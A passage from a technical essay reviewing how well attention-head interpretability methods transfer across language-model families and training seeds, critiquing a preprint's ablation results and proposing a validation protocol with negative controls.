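| Names | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to": Mary | Mary (name-movers) or John (S-Inhibition) | 90%, 88%, 59% |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17": 33 or higher | 32 | 99.6% for all three |
| Successor | "Monday Tuesday Wednesday Thursday Friday": Saturday | Friday | 79%, 81%, 76% |
| Variable binding | "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in": Paris | the first Paris | 49%, 79%, 91% |

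Xu also ablated the induction and previous-token heads found with the earlier cut-offs. On the name task (indirect-object identification), ablating a different class of heads reduced accuracy the most in each model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
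| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-Inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models prefer the correct name to the repeated one on nearly every prompt, yet their ablation results are quite different. Pythia's fall of 82 points is the largest effect in the study but one of the least well controlled. Xu describes it as infinitely larger than the effect of random heads, yet the table of ten-draw controls has no row for previous-token heads. The previous-token set contains eight heads, compared with five for name-movers and S-Inhibition heads. Eight heads make up 6% of Pythia's heads but only 3% of OLMoE's.

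Ablating the name-movers and the S-Inhibition heads together in Pythia had an effect that was not predictable from ablating either set alone. Accuracy fell by 53 points, and the logit difference went from 4.00 in favor of the correct name to 0.47 in favor of the wrong one. Xu takes this as evidence of a second route to the answer through the later layers. The name-movers in Pythia may therefore matter after all, at least when the S-Inhibition heads are missing.

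The preprint's remark that GPT-2 small cannot do the name task is puzzling, because Wang and colleagues found their circuit in that model. Xu reports that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 prefers the correct name on only 57% of prompts. This model may be the copy trained on FineWeb that appears in the first preprint. If so, it was trained separately, and on different text, from the model that Wang and colleagues studied.

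### Five possible outcomes of a screen

The heads that a screen selects can turn out to do several things, and Xu sorts the results into five categories:

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Primary cause | the largest loss for that model and task, at least 3 times the control's |
| Secondary cause | a loss of about 10 points or more, at least 3 times the control's, but another class does more damage |
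| Correlate | the expected attention pattern, but little or no loss |
| Interferer | ablation improves performance, both as a group and one head at a time |
| Null | an effect within about one standard deviation of the control, or at most twice its size |

These categories are useful because they separate heads that look right from heads the model relies on, whereas many studies report only whether they found a circuit. However, Xu doesn't always apply the stated thresholds. On the successor task, the selected heads in Pythia and OLMo caused 1.8 and 1.4 times as much damage as the controls. The summary grid lists both results as primary, although ratios below 2 should make them null. OLMo's name-movers, also at 1.8, are listed as secondary causes.

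### When removing the selected heads helps

Variable binding in Pythia 1B is the study's only clear case of interferers. The screen selected heads 7.2, 8.5, 8.7, 12.1 and 13.1, and ablating them raised the number of correct answers from 245 to 432 out of 500, a gain of 37 points. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. Xu also ablated each of the five heads alone, which raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points.

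Four of the five heads are attention sinks that attend to the city only secondarily. Xu suggests that what they write into the residual stream competes with the computation the task needs. These heads do contribute to other tasks, though. Head 13.1 is Pythia's strongest name-mover, heads 8.7 and 12.1 are on the S-Inhibition list, and removing head 8.5 together with four others lowers the model's score on greater-than by 69 points. A head can evidently belong to a group that one task depends on and to another group that interferes with a different task.

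Xu then fixed the screen by excluding all attention sinks. It now selected heads 0.2, 4.4, 7.0, 7.2 and 13.3, and ablating them lowered accuracy from 49% to 33%. Xu describes them as the real circuit. But head 7.2 was also among the original five, and removing it alone raised accuracy. Heads 4.4 and 7.0 belong to the three-head induction set, and removing only that set lowers accuracy by 14 points. The new screen may therefore have mostly found the induction heads again.

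The same filter failed on OLMo, where all five heads selected without it are attention sinks. Ablating them as a group lowered accuracy by 27 points. Ablating them individually lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points for three heads, raised it by 13 for one and had almost no effect for the last. With all attention sinks excluded, the screen selected five other heads whose removal changed accuracy by less than 1 point. More than three quarters of OLMo's heads are attention sinks, so the filter discards most of the model's heads, including those the task depends on. In OLMoE, ablating the filtered set raised accuracy by 3 points.

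Xu recommends ablating every selected head individually, which would have exposed the problem in both Pythia and OLMo. Individual effects don't reliably add up to the group's effect, although Xu says they approximately do. The individual gains from Pythia's five heads sum to at least 65 points, but the group gained only 37, and it couldn't have gained more than 51 because accuracy started at 49%.

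### Whether every model really uses a different class

The preprint's main claim is that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same primary class of heads at a comparable effect size. For each combination, the table lists the class associated with the largest loss of accuracy and the change in points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | previous-token, −82 | S-Inhibition, −32 | name-mover, −18 |
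| Greater-than | greater-than heads, −69 | greater-than heads, −0.6 | previous-token, −6 |
| Successor | self heads, −38 | self heads, −81 | previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | filtered set, −16 | previous-token, −32 | previous-token, −38 |

Three of OLMoE's four entries have the same primary class, and so does OLMo's entry for variable binding. On that task, OLMo lost 32 of its 79 points and OLMoE lost 38 of its 91, about 41% of the original accuracy in both cases. This contradicts the claim that no two models share a primary class "at a comparable effect size". That qualifier also makes the claim easy to satisfy elsewhere, because the twelve effects range from less than 1 point to 82, and any two will seldom be close.

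Some of the other differences depend on the choice of measure. On the greater-than task in OLMoE, ablating previous-token heads reduced the number of correct answers out of 500 by 30, compared with 23 for greater-than heads. But ablating the greater-than heads reduced the margin between valid and invalid years by more, 2.33 logits compared with 2.21. In OLMo, ablating the greater-than heads hardly changed accuracy but lowered the margin by 1.98 logits from an initial 5.0. A researcher who ranked by margin might well conclude that all three models rely on the same class of heads for this task.

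The classes also overlap, so two class names in the table can refer partly to the same heads. Pythia's highest-scoring "self" head on the successor task, 3.5, puts 91% of its attention on the previous token and 7% on the current one, and is also the model's strongest previous-token head. In OLMo, head 12.8 belongs to the induction set and is on the lists for name-movers, greater-than and variable binding. Heads selected by the same screen can also have little else in common. Of Pythia's five greater-than heads, one is an induction head, one is a strong attention sink, two are weak attention sinks, and one fits none of the six standard patterns.

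Xu hypothesizes from OLMoE's three previous-token entries that mixture-of-experts models build complicated tasks on top of previous-token heads. OLMoE's greater-than entry gives this little support because of the seven-answer gap and the reversed margins, and a dense model shows the same pattern on variable binding. The remaining entry is the successor task, where ablating previous-token heads lowered performance by 58 points and ablating the task's own heads lowered it by 2, or two prompts out of 118. This result also lacks a ten-draw control for the previous-token heads, which include one in OLMoE's first layer, where even random ablations can be destructive. Xu calls the hypothesis a starting point and proposes testing it on other mixture-of-experts models.

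The name task remains the best evidence that the primary class differs between models. But the advantage of OLMo's S-Inhibition heads over random heads fell from "infinite" to 4.8 times once Xu drew ten control sets. Xu also acknowledges that another seed of Pythia 1B might rely on a different class.

### Larger models and longer training

Other groups had earlier tested two narrower kinds of transfer, to a much larger model and across the sizes of one family. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied existing methods to Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, to study how it picks the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. Using attention patterns and direct contributions to the logits, they identified 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, that accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect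 on the correct letter. Patching all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

Lieberum and colleagues analysed the heads of Chinchilla 70B only, so their study doesn't show that the same task uses different heads in different models, although Xu cites it as evidence of this. The smaller models in the family, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, scored 25% and 26% when they had to give the letter, which is about chance for four options, so they had no ability to trace. The methods carried over from earlier work on small models, but the explanation of the heads' role didn't fully carry over even within Chinchilla. "Correct letter" heads seemed to look for the nth item in a list, but this only partly explained their behaviour when the labels were random letters instead of A to D.

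In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each with 154 training checkpoints. At every checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of edges that retained at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, around the time the models learned the name task. Individual heads later lost their roles, but performance held up. Tigges and colleagues conclude that other heads took over and the overall algorithm stayed the same.

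The roles and the algorithm recurred in this study, but the heads that carried them out changed. All the models belong to one family, Pythia, so the study tests size and training time and provides little evidence about other architectures. A comparison with earlier work on GPT-2 small suggests that the same role can have opposite effects on the same task in different families. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a token that the model already expects to repeat. In GPT-2 small, they lower the correct name's logit and hurt performance on the name task, but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they mostly lower the wrong name's logit and improve performance.

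Tigges and colleagues also count name-movers among the main contributors to the name task across these Pythia sizes, which is hard to reconcile with Xu's finding that ablating name-movers in Pythia 1B improves accuracy. Differences in method could explain the conflict. Tigges and colleagues scored only heads that were already in a causally selected circuit and checked the head types with path patching. Xu chose heads by attention alone and ablated them outright, which could let backup heads take over. A researcher would want to see both methods applied to the same checkpoint before attributing Xu's name-task result to model families.

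### Retrieval heads and what they write

Much of the other evidence on transfer across families comes from research on long texts. Wu and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval head" for heads that find a piece of information in a long context and copy it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) describes the original rule for identifying these heads. A researcher hides a short statement, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks about it. A head scores a point when the token it attends to most is inside the needle and is the same token that the model produces next. According to *DySCO* (2026), Wu and colleagues found a universal set of retrieval heads, typically less than 5% of all heads.

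Later studies support some of these findings within single families. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024), masking the top-ranked heads consistently did more harm than masking the same number of random heads. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) examined two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one for programming and one for reasoning. Both had few strong retrieval heads, nearly all in the second half of the layers. Because both versions belong to one family, their agreement doesn't show that retrieval heads would be in the same place in other families.

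The original rule only works when the answer appears word for word in the text. If the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower and the question asks who has been to Paris, a useful head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki". Gema and colleagues therefore score what a head writes towards the correct answer. For the token at position $j$, this is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \; u^{\top} W_O\, v_j$$

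where $\alpha_j$ is the attention to that token, $v_j$ the content that the head reads there, $W_O$ the matrix through which it writes, and $u$ the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the correct answer. In their illustration, one head puts 30% of its attention on the right place but writes nothing towards the answer, and scores about 0. Another puts only 8% there and scores 1.3.

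Their method, LOCOS, adds up these contributions over the needle and subtracts what a stretch of ordinary text of the same length contributes on average:

$$S = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{needle}} \phi_j$$

Here $n$ is the length of the needle and $N$ is the length of the whole text. With a needle of 20 tokens in a text of 2,020, a head that contributes 1.3 from the needle and 2.0 from the rest of the text scores $1.3 - 0.01 \times 2.0 = 1.28$. The subtraction removes heads that contribute to the answer regardless of which tokens they attend to.

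Gema and colleagues applied this rule to six models from three families: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. They ranked the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on 800 others. They ablated heads by replacing each one's query with its average, so that where the head attended no longer depended on the question. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one.

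Ablating 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B lowered this score from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating the top 50 heads under the original rule lowered it to 0.292, and ablating random heads left it at 0.358 or above. Ablating LOCOS heads also brought the score close to zero in four of the other five models. In the fifth, Qwen3-32B, it fell to 0.077, perhaps because 50 heads are a smaller share of a larger model. Ablating the same heads barely changed the models' arithmetic and recall of facts, so the damage was specific to finding information in the text.

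This result could be built into the method, since removing heads that write towards the answer is bound to lower the answer's logit. Gema and colleagues tested this by ablating the heads at the bottom of the ranking, which write strongly towards the answer from text outside the needle. This did no more harm than ablating random heads. However, the random heads came from anywhere in the model, while the LOCOS heads are concentrated in late layers in most of the models. Random heads from the same layers would have been a better comparison, because Pinier and colleagues' results show that the layer can matter a lot.

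The causal effect on the original test recurred in all three families, which is stronger evidence of transfer than most methods have. Other results varied more. A simpler score that uses only attention, with the same subtraction, did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1. It did better on Gemma-3-27B, where ablating its 20 top heads lowered the test score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. High-scoring heads were also spread more widely across layers in Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-3.1 than in the Qwen3 models.

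Gema and colleagues then ablated the heads on two other long-text benchmarks that were not used to choose them. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, ablating the LOCOS heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. But for both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1, ablating the heads found by the original rule hurt performance more on this benchmark. Ablating LOCOS heads hurt performance most in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The best method depends on the model and the task, as it did in Mueller and colleagues' comparison of circuit-discovery methods.

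LOCOS's top ten heads also overlap little with the top ten by patching, sharing only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore claim only that the heads LOCOS selects are important as a set.

### Heads that specialize in a subject

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, ranked heads by how well their outputs match a subject, such as countries, colours or numbers. The study was a peer-reviewed spotlight paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, according to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which includes it as a chapter. The method starts from a list of words on the subject. Each word's token has a direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. An algorithm picks the direction that best matches a head's outputs over many prompts, removes the part of the outputs that this direction explains, and repeats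 the process on the remainder, typically for 50 rounds. The head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that the chosen directions together explain.

The word list lets us use the same rule on any model, but each model's tokenizer must first split the words into tokens. A country name that is one token in one family may be two in another, so the list may not give exactly the same set of directions. Basile and colleagues also acknowledge that an incomplete or noisy list can cause the method to select the wrong heads.

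To test the heads, they reversed the sign of each selected head's output. This is a stronger intervention than ablation because it subtracts the head's contribution twice rather than once. In Mistral-7B, reversing eight heads chosen for countries (0.8% of the total) clearly lowered performance on questions whose answer is a country, while performance on other questions declined more slowly. Reversing random heads had little effect across ten sets, which were matched by layer and excluded the selected heads. Reversing 32 heads chosen for offensive words cut the number of toxic responses by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another. With random heads, the median number rose by 13% on the first set and fell by 5% on the second.

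These text-only tests all used Mistral-7B. The evidence from other families comes from models that also process images. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, reversing the top 32 heads for a classification task disrupted the model's answers on all six image datasets that Basile and colleagues tried. They report the same trends for a larger LLaVA model, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The rule therefore identified heads with a causal effect on image classification in several families, but the evidence for the specificity for countries and the reduction in toxic text comes only from Mistral-7B.

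## What a portable validation has to show

Researchers who try a method on a new model have no shared standard for success. Some accept finding similar heads, while others also require that ablating them has an effect. Quirke (2026) notes in the preprint *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that the field has no agreed protocol for validating its usual combination of ablation, patching and probing (training a simple classifier to read information from activations).

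### Five separate claims

When researchers call a method portable, they may mean any of five things:

1. The procedure runs on the new model.
2. Its thresholds, fixed on other models, still select a usable set of components.
3. The selected components have the role in question.
4. Removing them harms the same behaviour more than removing matched controls does.
5. They are in a comparable place, such as a similar relative depth.

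A portable validation should test the first four on seeds and families that were not used to set the procedure, the thresholds or the pass mark. The fifth, like the other kinds of correspondence that Trott lists, is a claim about the models rather than the method, so a method that correctly finds a head in layer 3 of one model and layer 11 of another has worked in both.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails. Xu could calculate the spread of participation ratios in all six copies of the 51-million-parameter model, but no single cut-off selected the chosen heads in every copy. For the successor task, Xu's rule takes the five heads that attend most to the current token. This rule returns five heads in any model, but the first one it returns in Pythia 1B is a previous-token head.

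The name task shows a gap between a head's role and its causal effect. Xu scored name-movers by how much more they attend to the correct name than to the repeated one. The best head in Pythia 1B scored 19.9, compared with 4.3 in OLMo 1B and 7.7 in OLMoE. Yet Pythia was the only model whose accuracy did not fall when Xu ablated the top five heads.

A component may still be in use even if ablating it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries, describes a tiny network that copies its input to two nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Removing one node changes nothing, because the other is enough. Something similar may happen with Pythia's name-movers, which seem to matter only when the S-Inhibition heads are missing.

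Components that matter causally can also be in different layers in different models. Xu's chosen heads passed the ablation test in two copies of the 51-million-parameter model, although they were in the first layer of one and the last two layers of the other. Position varies between families too. The strongest previous-token head is in layer 3 of Pythia 1B, layer 8 of OLMoE and layer 11 of OLMo 1B, all of which have 16 layers.

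Even the fourth claim does not establish what a component contributes. Quirke ablated five heads in Qwen2.5-7B that seemed to matter for adding and subtracting clock times. The log probability of the correct answer fell by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's normal activation while the model read the prompt reversed 82% of the effect. Quirke then moved that activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21, but a control transfer between prompts with the same operation produced a larger rise of 1.34. The head therefore seems to carry general information about the prompt, and the ablation alone would not have justified calling it an addition head.

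### Which claims the main studies tested

The table shows which claims each study tested in more than one trained model, whatever the result. A dash means the study used no threshold to select components.

| Study | Training runs per model | Families | Procedure | Thresholds | Role | Cause | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, code word | 6 | 1 | yes | no | one run | figures for two runs | yes |
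| Xu, induction | 1 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Xu, four tasks | 1 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Quirke | 1 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gema and colleagues | 1 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tigges and colleagues | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bali and colleagues | 50, or 5 at GPT-2 size | 1 | yes | – | by attention pattern | one run per configuration | yes |
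| Trott | 9 | 1 | yes | – | yes | no | yes |
| Rivière and Trott | 10 at the smallest size | 1 | yes | – | yes | original runs only | yes |
| Gurnee and colleagues | several | 2 | yes | yes | by activation | no | yes |

Only Gurnee and colleagues studied several training runs in more than one family, and they looked at neurons. None of these studies tested causal effects across several seeds in several families.

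The studies by Li and colleagues and by Méloux and colleagues mention seeds but don't belong in the table, because they varied prompts or settings on fixed models. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) is harder to classify. It repeats five analyses under the same protocol on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which is evidence about model families, but the three seeds in its stability check are probably sampling seeds.

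### Keeping calibration models out of the test

Testing a threshold on the same model used to choose it will tend to produce favorable results. Xu tried three ways of choosing induction heads in Pythia 410M. Ablating the six heads with the highest spectral scores removed 43% of the model's accuracy. Ablating a second set, which included heads with induction as a secondary role, removed 77%. Ablating every head with a selectivity above 50× removed 100%. Comparing these results was a reasonable way to develop a method, but Xu then also counts the 100% loss as verification of it.

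Without Pythia 410M, three tests of the 50× cut-off remain. Pythia 1B belongs to the same family as the calibration model, and OLMo 1B started with only 20 correct answers. That leaves OLMoE as the only reasonably informative test in a new family.

The 100× cut-off for previous-token heads may have a similar problem. Xu justifies it by noting that some heads have selectivities in the millions, but the only such heads in the preprint are in Pythia 1B, which is also a test model.

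Researchers can also tune a method by choosing among several screens. Xu recommends trying a screen for each plausible attention pattern and accepting the one that does best against its random control. If four screens each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 19% of the time. Testing the winner on new prompts and new control heads would reduce this problem.

Fixing the threshold alone isn't enough, because other details can change which heads a method finds. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) measured this in a model that processes images and text. Two random halves of the same data had 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads in common. Changing the image collection left a median of 84 in common, changing the type of question left 55, and changing the token positions whose attention counted towards the score left 49.

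### Counting trained models

The unit of replication is the trained model. A test on 2,000 prompts can measure one model's accuracy to within about two percentage points, but it still tests the method on only one model. Counting heads or prompts as separate replications makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

If a method succeeds on a share $p$ of all comparable models, the chance of $n$ successes in $n$ independent tests is $p^n$. The lowest success rate compatible with such a result, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the value at which this chance is 5%:

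$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For six successes in six seeds, this gives 61%. The table also includes results with one failure, for which the calculation adds the chance of no failures to the chance of exactly one.

| Successful models | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 5 of 6 | 42% |
| 6 of 6 | 61% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |

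A method that succeeds on all three models it is tested on could still fail on most models. Showing a success rate of at least 90% takes 29 successes without a failure.

Quirke's screen found a cleanly selective set of heads in 13 of 18 combinations of model and question type. Those combinations cover only three models, so they are better evidence of how the method's results vary between question types than of how well it would work on a fourth model.

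### Several seeds in several families

With one trained model per family, researchers can't separate the effect of the family from that of the seed. Suppose ablating a set of heads lowers accuracy by 30 points in a model from family A and by 10 points in one from family B. Two more seeds of A then give losses of 12 and 25 points, and two more of B give 28 and 21. The average loss is now 22 points for A and 20 for B, so most of the gap between the first two models came from variation between seeds.

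Researchers should test several training runs, each with a different seed, in each of several model families. If the budget allows 12 models, testing one model from each of 12 families would give the broadest evidence about overall success, but wouldn't show why the method failed on some of them. Testing four runs in each of three families would help explain the failures, but would cover fewer families.

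Some of the necessary models already exist. Bali and colleagues mention Parc, a collection with six seeds in each of three families. Two of these families, Mamba and RWKV, don't use standard attention heads, so a method that ranks heads can't run on them. A better starting point would be the ten runs of Pythia 160M in PolyPythias together with the five public runs of GPT-2 small that Nandan and colleagues used. Both models have 144 heads, which makes their base rates easier to compare.

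### Negative controls

Researchers also need to know whether a method reports a finding when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

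*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-discovery methods produced plausible findings in networks with random weights. It also reports new experiments in which probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from every layer of BERT, an older language model. But the probes did not do significantly better on any layer than on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

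In Pythia 160M, probes predicted the location of places from their names. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and still explained 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained model's final layers did significantly better, so the model had learned something more about location. Anyone who compared it only with guessing would have credited its layers with information that was already in the token vectors.

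The paper's test calculates the score $T$ for the real model and for $B$ randomized copies:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with a score of at least } T}{B+1}$$

With 20 randomized copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. The test works with different kinds of randomization, but the choice affects what the result means. Randomizing all the weights tests whether the method finds the same structure in any network with that architecture, while randomizing the layers but keeping the token vectors tests whether the layers add anything beyond those vectors.

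These experiments used probes, but the same control would be useful for rankings of attention heads. Pythia's first-layer heads have high participation ratios before training, so ranking heads by this ratio would produce a top 30 even in an untrained model. A selectivity cut-off should do better, because a head that spreads its attention evenly has a selectivity of about 1. Researchers who shuffle a trained model's weights should shuffle the numbers within each matrix, because reordering whole heads would leave the model unchanged.

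A task that the model cannot do is another useful control. Xu's 124-million-parameter GPT-2 gave the right answer on only 13% of the name prompts. Xu left this model out of the ablations, but a screen for name-movers would still have returned five heads. Testing these heads could show whether the criteria for success are too lenient.

A negative result also needs a check, because the test may be unable to detect an effect. For some later experiments, Quirke counted a run only if it met certain conditions, such as the model answering enough questions correctly and the intervention measurably changing its output. One test on Llama failed these conditions, so Quirke counted it as evidence neither for nor against the hypothesis. Quirke also showed that a similar intervention could transfer internal states already known to carry a task.

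### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an attention score can find induction heads in small language models. The numbers below are examples, since the field has no standard values.

1. Use four of the ten Pythia 160M runs to choose the prompts, the score, its cut-off and the ablation method. Keep the other six for a separate test on new seeds.
2. Publish the code, every setting and the pass mark before examining any test model.
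3. Select five runs of GPT-2 small and five runs of another small family, which the researcher may have to train.
4. Check that each model answers at least 20% of the prompts correctly. The three larger models in Xu's study fell far short of this, so the prompts would have to be easier, perhaps with whole passages repeated.
5. Select heads on one set of prompts and ablate them on another. Count a success if the selected set contains no more than 10% of the heads, they show the expected attention pattern on the new prompts, and removing them eliminates at least half of the correct answers. The loss must also exceed that from each of 19 random sets matched by layer.
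6. Apply the same cut-off to 20 copies with shuffled weights. It should select no heads in at least 19 of them.
7. Pass the method if it succeeds on at least nine of the ten test models.

A method that works on half of all models would pass the last step about 1% of the time. One that works on 90% of models would pass 74% of the time, so about a quarter of such methods would fail. More test models would reduce that risk. These figures assume that the models succeed or fail independently, but runs from one family may well fail together. The researcher should therefore also report results for each of the two families separately.

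The report should list every model and any claim that failed on it. A cut-off that selects no heads suggests a different problem from a set of heads that attends to the right tokens but has no causal effect. A model that cannot do the task counts as neither a success nor a failure, and the researcher should replace it with another run named in advance. If the researcher changes the cut-off to make the method work on a failed model, that model becomes a calibration model, and the revised method needs new test models.

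### The cost for large models

Nobody is likely to train ten copies of a 70-billion-parameter model to test an interpretability method. Xu considers even a six-seed comparison at one billion parameters too expensive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that its statistical checks take little enough compute to run even on large models. Randomizing one block, rotating the residual stream or shuffling labels requires no retraining, and a bootstrap over prompts can reuse stored activations. These checks make negative controls practical for large models, but they don't show whether a method's results hold across training seeds.

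Public collections such as PolyPythias can provide some models trained with different seeds, and training small models takes little compute. Bali and colleagues trained 1,200 of their models on only 2 billion tokens each. A researcher can use these small models to estimate how much results vary between seeds, then test the method, without further changes, on one large model from each of several families.

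However, small models can't fully substitute for large ones. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads varied more between seeds in the middle layers of deeper models. Rivière and Trott found that the heads they identified in Pythia 14M often stopped attending to the relevant word when its position or part of speech changed, while several heads in Pythia 410M handled such changes well. Pythia 410M's representations also explained 52% of the variation in human judgments of word meaning, compared with 15% for Pythia 14M. Repeating the analysis on ten copies of Pythia 14M therefore gives little evidence of how stable the more robust heads of Pythia 410M are.

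Testing on a large model can still show that a method fails outside the conditions it was developed in. But if the method passes on every small model and fails on a single 70-billion-parameter one, researchers can't tell whether the size, the family or the seed is responsible.
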